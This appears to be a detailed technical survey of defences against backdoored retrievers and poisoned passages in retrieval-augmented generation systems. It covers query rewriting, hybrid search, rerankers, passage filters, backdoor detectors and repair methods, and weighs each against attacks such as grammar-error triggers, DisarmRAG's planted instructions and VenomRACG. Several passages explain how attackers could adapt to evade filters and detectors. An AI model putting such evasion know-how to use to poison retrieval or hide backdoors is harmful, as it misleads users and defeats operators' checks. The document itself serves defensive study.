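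Long and colleagues call query rewriting a robust defence in their appendix but dismiss it as impractical in their main text. One objection is that developers would have to anticipate the attack. Developers would have to decide to rewrite queries, but they wouldn't need to know the trigger. ChatGPT received only a general request to paraphrase and rewrite, with no mention of grammar. Some systems, such as search agents, already rewrite queries for other reasons and may have this protection unintentionally.

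The more serious objection is that paraphrasing may change a query's meaning and hurt retrieval. Long and colleagues report only the attack's success on paraphrased queries, not retrieval accuracy. Paraphrasing might well improve accuracy on queries with errors, since errors make retrieval worse, but it could reduce accuracy on clean queries, which are the large majority.

In the full collection, the backdoored retriever's safe retrieval accuracy at *k* = 5 on WebQuestions was 15.1 points lower for faulty queries than for clean ones. If 5% of queries contained a suitable error and rewriting recovered the whole difference, overall safe accuracy would rise by roughly 0.76 points, and a loss of only 0.8 points on the clean queries would cancel that gain. An operator may still accept the trade, because spam or propaganda in the results can do more harm than a missed answer. But judging the trade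 requires the accuracy of paraphrased clean queries, which is missing.

Grammar correction changes less of the query than a paraphrase does, so it should carry less risk. Long and colleagues decided against it without testing it. They argue that victims don't know the type of trigger, that the errors are too varied to summarise, and that single-token changes are hard to recognise as grammar errors.

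These arguments are weak for most of the triggers that Long and colleagues used. They built their table of errors by reversing the corrections in NUCLE, so if an annotator changed "a" to "the", the attack may change "the" to "a". Researchers train grammar correctors on NUCLE and similar collections, so a corrector learns to undo the substitutions that the attack makes. It also handles many kinds of error at once, without anyone summarising them. The last argument does hold for "word choice" errors, which were among the strongest triggers, because a sentence with an odd synonym can be grammatical and a corrector might leave it alone.

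An operator could also correct errors in the passages before computing their vectors. This would remove the errors in the attacker's passages that the encoder matches with faulty queries. It would take one pass over the collection instead of a step in every search, though 21 million passages is a lot of text to correct. The operator could use the corrected text only to compute the vectors and still show users the original.

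### Triggers that survive rewriting

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes defences for language models, including some that rewrite the text on the assumption that this removes the trigger but keeps the meaning. Some of these translate the text into German and back. The paper also describes ONION, which deletes words one at a time and measures how the perplexity changes. A large fall suggests that the deleted word didn't belong.

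A model that paraphrases a question would probably drop TrojanRAG's rare tokens, such as "cf", since they add nothing to the meaning. It would often remove a stock phrase such as "Can you tell me" as well. ONION might have more trouble with the rare tokens, because the attacker types the token three times. Deleting one copy leaves two, so the text remains almost as odd as before.

Rewriting queries should fail against the backdoor of Clop and Teglia, who tied a topic to one document, because a useful rewrite keeps the topic. For example, a question about nutrition must still be about nutrition after it is rewritten.

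Query rewriting could either remove or introduce the trigger word "author". A rewriter could turn "Who is the author of *Dracula*?" into "Who wrote *Dracula*?", or make the opposite change and add the trigger to a clean query. The effect would depend on which wording the rewriter tends to produce, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a rewriter that avoids it. Xu and colleagues, who built the "author" backdoor, tested it against seven detectors and a method of cleaning the retriever, which belong with defences that inspect or repair the encoder.

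The closest test of query rewriting against a trigger that carries meaning is on DisarmRAG. Its edited retriever still returned the attacker's instructions for almost all reworded questions. The attack's success dropped modestly, which seems to be due to the false passages rather than the backdoor. The attacker could probably reduce this drop by opening each passage with a different version of the question.

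Paraphrasing also did little to stop corpus poisoning in tests on encoders without a backdoor. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack that tunes each document to a range of questions people might ask on a subject. Paraphrasing the query lowered its success rate on biomedical questions only from 78.34% to 75.10%, and paraphrasing the documents lowered it to 74.37%. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the attacker's documents still appeared in the results for more than 93% of paraphrased queries on every question set. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes a version of the defence that writes five paraphrases and picks one at random. This makes the wording harder to predict, but all five have the same meaning.

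### Combining retrievers

A backdoor affects only the encoder that contains it, so adding a second retriever can counter it. BM25 suits this role because it has no learned encoder to poison. Zhong and colleagues found that 50 passages optimised on Contriever did not reach BM25's top 20 for any test query. Their passages optimised against BM25 itself, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, also had a success rate of zero.

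Dai and colleagues tested such a combination on an edited retriever, using GPT-4o mini and Natural Questions. They put both scores on a common scale and ranked passages by

$$r=0.3\,r_{\text{BM25}}+0.7\,r_{\text{dense}}$$

DisarmRAG's instructions still appeared in the top five every time, and its success rate fell only from 94% to 90%.

The weights make this a weak test of the idea. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. The instructions share few words with the question, so BM25 might give them 0, while the edited encoder gives them close to 1. With weights of 0.3 for BM25 and 0.7 for the encoder, their total is about 0.70. A genuine passage with a BM25 score of 0.6 then needs a dense score above 0.74 to rank above them. With equal weights, the instructions would total about 0.50, and the genuine passage would need a dense score above 0.40. Dai and colleagues report results for only one set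 of weights.

Another common method combines ranks instead of scores. Each list adds 1/(60 + rank) to a passage's total. A passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other gets 1/61, or 0.016, while one ranked tenth on both gets 2/70, or 0.029. This should push out text that only the backdoored encoder ranks highly. The attacker could add the question's words to the instructions so that BM25 retrieves them too. DisarmRAG's false passages already begin with the question, so a combined search ranks them highly.

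A second retriever may be most useful against the backdoor in search agents that hides good evidence. A passage filter can only remove bad results, while BM25 can find good evidence that the first retriever missed, at least when the question and the evidence share words. This defence requires a second index and may lose some accuracy on clean queries if BM25 gets too much weight.

A reranker is a network that reads the query and a candidate passage together and scores the match, so it can check passages without using the retriever's vectors. Dai and colleagues accept that a trusted reranker may reduce the damage but point out that an attacker could tamper with it too. In a feasibility check on 50 questions, they edited a reranker so that its average score for a question paired with the attacker's instructions rose from 0.000 to 0.999. Scores for other pairs changed by less than 0.005.

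The starting score of 0.000 suggests that an unmodified reranker rates the instructions as irrelevant and would put them near the bottom. To use this as a defence, the operator would only have to fetch more candidates than the language model reads. To get around it, the attacker would have to persuade the victim to adopt a second tampered model, or to take both models from the same source. Dai and colleagues did not test a reranker in a complete system.

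A clean reranker should also demote the off-topic passages that the grammar backdoor retrieves and the Pavia Cathedral article that search agents received for unrelated questions. It would do little against a false passage that directly addresses the question or vulnerable code that does what the programmer asked for.

### Filters for retrieved passages

Many defences act after retrieval, on the few passages given to the language model. *InceptionRAG* describes several that it tested its attack against. AVFilter looks for passages that attract abnormally much of the language model's attention. FilterRAG removes passages that overlap too much with the query. Another filter looks for contradictions and keeps the largest set of passages that agree with each other.

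A filter that keeps the largest consistent set of passages fails if most of the passages are the attacker's. Suppose four of five passages say that China will host the next Olympic Games and one names the real host. The filter keeps the four false passages and discards the correct one. An attacker who adds passages to an ordinary retriever's collection may struggle to get such a majority, but a backdoored encoder can provide it. The same problem affects RobustRAG, which processes passages separately and combines the answers. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, RobustRAG can certify 69 to 71% of answers as correct on one multiple-choice set, but only while good evidence outweighs bad.

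*GuardRAG* (2026) tries to identify poisoned passages by their similarity to each other. It retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, clusters the rest and deletes suspicious clusters. In 896 of 900 cases, drawn from three attacks and three datasets, the poisoned passages were closer to each other than to the harmless ones. In 862 cases, they all fell into one cluster. The published description covers poisoned documents and does not involve a backdoored encoder.

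Several backdoors wouldn't produce such a cluster. The grammar backdoor retrieves passages on unrelated subjects, and the topic backdoor and the cathedral attack each promote a single document. DisarmRAG's false passages should cluster, since they all support the same answer to the same question, but its instructions would fall outside the cluster.

TrustRAG also clusters the retrieved passages, then compares their content before the model answers. Dai and colleagues tested DisarmRAG against TrustRAG and two systems designed for accuracy rather than security. Self-RAG trains the language model to judge what it retrieves, and InstructRAG has it write out reasons for using or ignoring each passage. The table gives the attack's success rates.

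| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Self-RAG | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% |
| TrustRAG, attacker's instructions adapted | 75% | 62% | 78% |

The TrustRAG row understates the defence. TrustRAG stopped most attacks that weren't adapted to it, cutting the average success rate of DisarmRAG's original instructions from about 88% to 21.83%. The rate rose to 71.67% after Dai and colleagues rewrote the instructions to counter TrustRAG, a change they call a tentative adaptation. PoisonedRAG, which has no backdoor, reached 18% under TrustRAG.

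Dai and colleagues also built an outlier filter. It measures two forms of fluency and the lexical density of each retrieved passage, expresses each as a distance *z* from the median, and combines them:

$$A=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2}$$

DisarmRAG's success rate under this filter was 89%, compared with 43% when HotFlip supplied the instructions and 34% when GASLITE did. This is unsurprising, because all three of the filter's features describe style and DisarmRAG's text is plain English. The filter may have a further weakness if it takes its medians from the retrieved passages. DisarmRAG usually fills all five places, so the filter would be comparing the attacker's passages with each other.

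A filter that looks for instructions might do better, since text that tells a language model how to answer rarely belongs in an encyclopedia. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists one such filter, Instruct-Detector. Dai and colleagues dismiss pattern-based filters because their instructions have no fixed wording, but they did not test a trained detector, which doesn't need fixed wording. Such a detector would not help against backdoors that retrieve false statements or irrelevant text.

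The survey covers 56 papers on defence, published up to April 2026, and finds that few test an attacker who knows the defence. It counts only two that protect against attacks spread over unknown future queries, and both protect private data from extraction. None of the 56 therefore deals mainly with attacks that use a common-word trigger to corrupt answers to questions nobody could list in advance. The survey recommends relying less on spotting odd-looking text and more on where a passage came from and how it behaves across many queries. One such check is to count how often the retriever returns each document.

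Several defences together should be harder to evade than one. *SilentRetrieval* describes a layered defence that filters passages by perplexity, looks for outlying vectors, reranks the remaining passages and limits how much any single passage can influence the answer. Combining measures at the retrieval and answering stages worked best against the paper's own attack, which was again corpus poisoning.

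### Results by defence

The third column of the table shows whether the test used an attack with a backdoored encoder. The DisarmRAG results are the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, on Natural Questions unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Trigger | Backdoored encoder? | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 likelihood filter | Grammar errors | Yes, though the filter reads only the passages | Attacker passages look ordinary | One language-model run per passage |
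| Vector-length filter | Grammar errors | Unclear which model supplied the vectors | Attacker passages look ordinary | Almost none |
| Perplexity check | One question (DisarmRAG) | Yes | 94% before and after | One language-model run per passage |
| Paraphrasing the query | Grammar errors | Yes | ASR@50 from 15.26% to 1.33% | A language-model call per query; effect on accuracy not measured |
| Paraphrasing the query | One question (DisarmRAG) | Yes | 94% to 83% | The same |
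| Paraphrasing the query | None (*MIRAGE*) | No | 78% to 75% | The same |
| Grammar correction | Grammar errors | Not tested | Unknown | A small model run per query |
| BM25 combined with the dense retriever | One question (DisarmRAG) | Yes, with one set of weights | 94% to 90% | A second index |
| Unmodified reranker | One question (DisarmRAG) | Not tested in a full system | Scores the instructions at 0.000 | A network run per candidate passage |
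| Outlier filter | One question (DisarmRAG) | Yes | 94% to 89% | A language-model run per retrieved passage |
| TrustRAG | One question (DisarmRAG) | Yes | 88% to 22%, or 72% after the attacker adapts (average of three sets) | Clustering and extra language-model work per query |
| Clustering in *GuardRAG* | None | No | Planted passages closer to each other in 896 of 900 cases | Extra retrieval and clustering per query |

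## Defences that inspect or repair the encoder

An operator who doubts a downloaded retriever can look for signs of a backdoor in its query vectors, weights or training data. On one backdoored retriever, the best detectors separated queries with the trigger from other queries almost perfectly, but they did not reveal whether the retriever had a backdoor. Further training meant to repair the same retriever left the backdoor almost intact.

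### Why detectors need adapting

Most backdoor detectors were made for classifiers and depend on class labels. With the street-sign classifier from *BadNets*, a defender could collect every image the model labels as a speed limit and check whether the images form two groups, real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest input change that makes a classifier assign that label to every input. A label that needs a far smaller change than the others is probably the attacker's target.

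A retriever has no class labels, and passages are the nearest equivalent. Running a separate search for each of 21 million passages would take far too long, though, and a backdoor that only hides useful evidence doesn't have a single target passage.

Xu and colleagues therefore built seven detectors for retrieval and tested them on their search-agent backdoors in September 2026. Each detector scores every query by how suspicious it looks. Six of them borrow the idea of a classifier defence but leave out parts of the original, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original methods work.

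### Looking for unusual vectors

Activation clustering assumes that triggered queries form a small group of their own. It encodes a sample of queries, compresses each vector to at most 50 numbers, splits the vectors into two clusters, and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. A query's score is its distance from the centre of the larger cluster minus its distance from the centre of the smaller one, so a query at distances of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.6.

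The method finds two clusters whether or not there is a backdoor. If the sample divides more naturally into questions about people and questions about places, the smaller cluster is unrelated to a trigger.

The spectral signatures detector subtracts the average query vector from each query's vector and finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. Each query's score is the square of its component along that direction.

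This works because a backdoor tends to shift triggered queries in a common direction. If a share *ε* of the queries contains the trigger, and the trigger shifts them by a distance *d*, the shift adds this much variance:

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^{2}$$

A shift of 1 adds 0.029 to the variance when 3% of queries are triggered, but only 0.0005 when 0.05% are. Ordinary differences in subject between queries will probably outweigh the smaller increase. The detector can therefore work only if the trigger is fairly common in the sample or shifts queries a long way.

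### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues based their version on Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, a 2022 method for language models. It puts an artificial token vector *u* in front of ordinary questions and adjusts *u* to maximise the average of

$$D_{\text{suspect}}(x,u)-0.5\,D_{\text{clean}}(x,u)$$

*D* is one minus the cosine similarity between a question's vector with *u* and its vector without it. The first term uses the suspect encoder and the second uses a clean reference encoder. A token that moves questions by 0.8 in the suspect encoder and 0.2 in the reference scores 0.7. A token that moves them by 0.8 in both scores only 0.4. Such a token probably changes the meaning of a question for any encoder.

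The detector then compares *u* with every token in each query and takes the highest similarity as the query's score. If the search worked, *u* is close to the trigger word, so queries containing that word score highly.

The Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO versions use the same code in separate runs, so they amount to one test. Both need a clean reference encoder, which an operator may not have. Xu and colleagues can also translate *u* back into real tokens but don't report whether this recovered the word "author". A recovered trigger would be more useful to an operator than any score because the operator could test it directly.

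### Disturbing the query

The other three detectors alter a query and measure how the retriever's output changes. The simplest measures how stable the top results are. It makes eight versions of the query, adding one harmless word such as "please" or "briefly" to each, and retrieves three passages for each version. If the original query returns passages A, B and C and a new version returns A, B and D, the two lists share two of the four distinct passages, which gives a distance of 0.5. The score is the average distance over the eight versions. Triggered queries may have unusual scores because the trigger influences the results more than the rest of the question does.

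Xu and colleagues' version of RAP uses the same eight queries but measures how far the query's vector moves. It treats a query as suspicious if the vector moves much more or much less than usual. The original RAP trains a perturbation for this purpose, while this version only inserts fixed words.

STRIP makes a larger change. It joins the first half of the question to the second halves of eight other questions, retrieves three passages for each mixture and computes the entropy of all the results:

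$$H=-\sum_d p_d\ln p_d$$

where *p_d* is the share of results that are document *d*. If all 24 results differ, the entropy is 3.18. If one document appears in all eight lists and the other 16 results differ, it falls to 2.48. A trigger that keeps bringing back one document should therefore lower the entropy. Xu and colleagues count unusually high entropy as suspicious too.

### Results on a backdoored E5

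The main test used 1,000 unaltered questions from MuSiQue, of which 30 contained the trigger "author". The first four detectors in the table below ran 200 times. Each run fitted them to 128 questions, with no labels showing which contained the trigger, and then used them to score the other 872.

The tests use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered query scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two triggered queries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered query scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random scores give about 50%.

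An AUROC of 10% separates the groups as well as one of 90%, but in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 50 over *N* runs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\text{AUROC}_i-50\right|$$

A distance of zero from 50 means no separation, and a distance of 50 means perfect separation. With only 30 triggered questions, random scores would still be about 4 points from 50 on average. The table covers two backdoored versions of E5, one that hides useful evidence and one that promotes the article on Pavia Cathedral.

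| Detector | Distance from chance, hidden evidence | Distance from chance, cathedral article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Activation clustering | 41.22 | 35.29 |
| Trigger inversion (PICCOLO) | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| Stability of the top results | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| STRIP | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP | 11.35 | 6.33 |

Spectral signatures achieved near-perfect separation on the backdoor that hides evidence, and the stability test did nearly as well without access to the encoder's vectors. However, that test searched only the passages linked to the questions and about 50,000 others, so it might perform differently on all of Wikipedia.

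STRIP may perform poorly because it discards half of each question. When "author" is in the second half, the mixtures no longer contain the trigger. If this happened to half of the triggered questions and STRIP worked perfectly on the rest, its AUROC would be 75%, close to the 72% it reached on the cathedral backdoor. RAP was barely better than chance on the first backdoor and no better on the second.

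These detectors would be harder to use than the table suggests, because triggered questions do not always differ from clean ones in the same direction. On the cathedral backdoor, the stability test had an AUROC of 16%, and flagging the least stable questions would have selected almost entirely clean ones. Triggered questions had steadier results, presumably because the cathedral article stayed in the top three whatever word the test added.

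In some runs, activation clustering gave higher scores to clean questions than to triggered ones. On the cathedral backdoor, its AUROC averaged 68%, which is 18 points above chance, but individual runs were on average 35 points away from chance, some above and some below. If the distance was similar in every run, about a quarter of the runs scored clean questions higher.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a detector catches all 30 triggered questions and wrongly flags 5% of the 970 clean ones. It would flag about 78 questions, and fewer than half would contain the trigger. On TriviaQA, where "author" appears in 0.8% of questions, only about one in seven flagged questions would contain it.

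The scores also apply to individual queries, not to the retriever as a whole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report no scores for an ordinary E5. Questions containing "author" are mostly about books and writers, so an ordinary encoder probably places them near each other, and some of the separation might exist without a backdoor. Until someone runs the clean encoder through the same tests, an operator can't tell how large a distance should cause concern.

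An operator could get closer to determining whether the encoder has a backdoor by checking what the flagged queries have in common. In the example with 78 flagged questions, "author" would appear in 38% of them but in only 3% of all questions. The operator could then test that word on its own. This method requires a log that already contains triggered queries, so it would not detect a rare token that the attacker hasn't yet typed.

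Xu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can weaken these signals before publishing the checkpoint while the backdoor continues to work.

### Inspecting the code collection

A defender can run similar detectors on the texts that a retriever searches. Li and colleagues ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and KillBadCode on the code collections that BadCode and VenomRACG poison. KillBadCode, which is specific to code, learns which short sequences of tokens are normal, marks tokens that break these patterns, and removes every function that contains a marked token.

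The table shows recall, which here is the share of the planted functions that each detector caught.

| Trigger word | Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| given | BadCode | 82.22% | 4.44% | 68.89% |
| given | VenomRACG | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| file | BadCode | 78.02% | 3.72% | 100% |
| file | VenomRACG | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| get | BadCode | 71.52% | 6.19% | 100% |
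| get | VenomRACG | 75% | 0% | 55% |

KillBadCode caught every BadCode function for "file" and "get", but about two thirds for "given". The paper's introduction mentions only the 100%.

KillBadCode flagged none of VenomRACG's markers. Its results against the attack look respectable because it removed some of the planted functions, which happened to contain other tokens it flagged as unusual. It flagged exactly the same tokens in a collection with no planted functions. Li and colleagues reasonably call these removals incidental.

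They don't report how many ordinary functions the detectors removed, which matters because a detector that removes everything has a recall of 100%. If KillBadCode's odd tokens were as common in ordinary functions as in the planted ones, it would delete at least 12,000 of the 22,176 functions in the collection. The true number is probably lower, because the planted functions come from large projects and may be longer than ordinary ones. But losing even a few thousand functions would make the filter hard to use.

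The comparison between the attacks is also uneven. BadCode is much weaker, so Li and colleagues planted more of its functions to match VenomRACG's success rate. The percentages are consistent with 45 BadCode functions for "given" and 323 for each of the other two words, but only ten VenomRACG functions in each of two settings. Clustering finds larger groups more easily, which should make BadCode easier to detect. Even so, it caught a slightly larger share of VenomRACG's functions for "get", which contradicts the paper's statement that VenomRACG was harder to detect for every word. With so few VenomRACG functions, however, detecting one more or one fewer changes the recall by five points.

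Spectral signatures worked very well on E5 but failed here, and the variance formula suggests a reason. Ten functions make up 0.05% of the collection, compared with 3% of the MuSiQue questions, so the same shift would add about 65 times less variance. BadCode's 323 functions would add more, but its marker changes only part of one name and probably moves a function's vector very little.

### Inspecting the training data

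The training data would be a better place to look for VenomRACG. The attack puts its marker, a rare name, in every training function whose description contains the trigger word. If "file" is as common in the training descriptions as in the test queries, about 26,000 of the 412,178 training functions contain the marker, and almost no others do. A simple count of how often each name appears with each description word should reveal this.

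The victim can't do that count, because the attacker publishes the checkpoint but keeps the training data. Inspecting the data is more realistic against the grammar and topic backdoors, because their victims train on data from the attacker and can examine it. In Long and colleagues' main experiment, a fifth of the training pairs contained added errors, which a grammar checker might well detect. In the training data for Clop and Teglia's topic backdoor, many queries share one correct document. A defender could look for such documents, although a popular document may also answer many honest queries.

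### Checking the weights

DisarmRAG reacts to a few chosen questions, so few or no triggered queries may appear in the operator's logs. Dai and colleagues argue that trigger inversion would almost certainly fail too, but they didn't test it. This is plausible for the method described above, because it searches for a single token that affects many questions, and DisarmRAG's trigger is the meaning of a whole question.

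Dai and colleagues tested whether their edit to Contriever left traces in the weights. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Earlier research on language models found that planting a backdoor can concentrate more of the total in a few large values. Dai and colleagues compared the edited layers with the same layers in the original Contriever and in the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

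The three models were indistinguishable. In each, the four largest singular values held 9% of the total, the eight largest 11% and the 32 largest 20%. Two measures comparing whole distributions also showed almost no difference. The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, because a real defender wouldn't know which layers to examine.

However, singular values leave out much of what a matrix does. These two matrices both have singular values of 3 and 1:

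$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two matrices with the same singular values can send the same input to different places. For example, one can turn (1, 0) into (3, 0) while the other turns it into (0, 3). An attacker could therefore change where an encoder places a query without changing the singular values.

A defender who has the original file could subtract its weights from the suspect ones instead. If the checkpoint is presented as an exact copy of Contriever, any difference would show that it had been altered. Dai and colleagues don't report this test. An attacker could avoid it by presenting the checkpoint as a fine-tuned version, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights. The defender would then have to tell a small malicious change from a larger legitimate one.

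### Attempts at repair

Effective repair would make detection less important, because an operator could apply it to every downloaded retriever. Xu and colleagues tried three repair methods on E5 with the trigger "author", using 27,500 clean training pairs.

The first was ordinary fine-tuning for 5 to 30 passes through the clean pairs. The second set the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers to zero, then fine-tuned the rest. Pruning is used because a backdoor may depend on parts of the network that do little for clean inputs.

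The third method, adapted from an image-classification defence called BPO, plants a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows, then trains the encoder to stop responding to it. If both backdoors rely on the same parts of the network, removing the planted one may also damage the attacker's. One version ties the planted trigger to many different documents, and the other to a single document.

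The table shows the F1 of the agent's answers in percent. A successful repair would bring the triggered figures close to the clean ones. The table lists two starting points because the BPO tests began from a different backdoored checkpoint, whose figures match those of the cathedral backdoor.

| Repair | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
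| None, first checkpoint | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| None, second checkpoint | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| BPO, many documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| BPO, one document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

None of the repairs recovered even one F1 point on triggered questions, and BPO made the answers slightly worse. These are each method's best results, because Xu and colleagues picked the amount of training that gave the highest F1 on those questions. An operator couldn't do this without knowing the trigger. Training for longer did not steadily improve the results.

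BPO removed the backdoor that the defender had planted but not the original one. In a check on 512 training pairs with the single-document version, the defender's trigger retrieved its document every time after planting and never after removal. The two backdoors evidently did not share enough of the network for one removal to affect both.

The contrastive loss helps explain why fine-tuning did so little. Xu and colleagues divided the similarity scores by a temperature of 0.01 during fine-tuning. If the correct passage leads a wrong one by 0.1 in cosine similarity, it gets *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight in the loss, and the pair has almost no effect on the encoder. Most clean queries also lack the trigger, so they provide little training signal to change how the encoder responds to it.

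The choice of data may have made repair harder. The attacker also trained on 27,500 clean pairs from the same source, apparently the same pairs used for the repair. If so, the encoder had already learned to rank them correctly with the backdoor in place. New clean pairs would be a fairer test, especially if they contained many different words from real queries. A defender could also insert common words at random into queries and train the encoder to return the correct passages, since the inserted words might include the trigger.

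The other two methods were also limited. The pruning removed small weights rather than neurons that stay inactive on clean queries. The BPO version was a first attempt to adapt an image defence to retrieval, and Xu and colleagues leave a better adaptation to future work. Their results agree with the CareAttack experiment, in which an edited retriever kept most of its backdoor after further training, but that experiment was also a mild test.

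### Training a replacement

The safest response to a suspect checkpoint is to discard it and train another from a base model that the operator trusts. A backdoor that exists only in the discarded weights can't reach the new encoder, so the operator doesn't need to find the trigger. But retraining fails if the base model has a backdoor or the training data contain poisoned pairs.

This defence takes computing time and may reduce accuracy. The clean retrievers in the search-agent experiments give a rough estimate of the accuracy loss. Xu and colleagues trained the well-known MS MARCO version of Contriever for one pass over Agentic-R's data. Its F1 was 4.5 points lower than the downloaded E5's on HotpotQA and 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA, although part of the gap comes from differences between Contriever and E5.

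### Comparing with a reference encoder

An operator who wants to keep the checkpoint can compare it with a trusted one on the same queries. For some backdoors, a shift in average accuracy is enough to raise suspicion. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt TrojanRAG, top-100 recall rose by 2.3 points on Natural Questions but fell by 7.5 on HotpotQA and 7.0 on MS MARCO, although fine-tuning without a backdoor might do the same. A single DisarmRAG edit changed accuracy too little to stand out.

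Comparing the two encoders one common word at a time, using only the queries that contain that word, should be more sensitive. The search-agent test on unaltered questions containing "author" made this comparison for one word. The fall in correct answers on HotpotQA was so large that it would probably stand out even if the operator checked a thousand words. The smaller fall on TriviaQA would be harder to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues knew which word to check, so they did not test the full search. The method also needs enough queries for each word, and it would miss a backdoor triggered by a single question.

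### Knowing where a checkpoint came from

Operators often use retrievers from people they know little about. Among the modified versions of BGE-M3 that Dai and colleagues list, two for Spanish law had about 75,000 downloads each, and one for English law had 12,800. Some versions only convert the model to a smaller file format, and one of these had 12,330 downloads. An attacker could also change the weights during conversion, and users may check a converted model less carefully because it is supposed to behave like the original.

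Dai and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration of this risk, in which the company Mithril Security hid an altered language model on Hugging Face. Dai and colleagues don't test any method of checking where a retriever came from.

A digital signature would let an operator confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. This would stop an attacker who poses as a mirror for well-known weights, the route Kurita and colleagues described in 2020, but not one who publishes a backdoored retriever under their own name, because that attacker can sign the file too. To rule out a backdoor from the publisher, the operator would need the training data and a record of the training detailed enough for someone else to repeat it.
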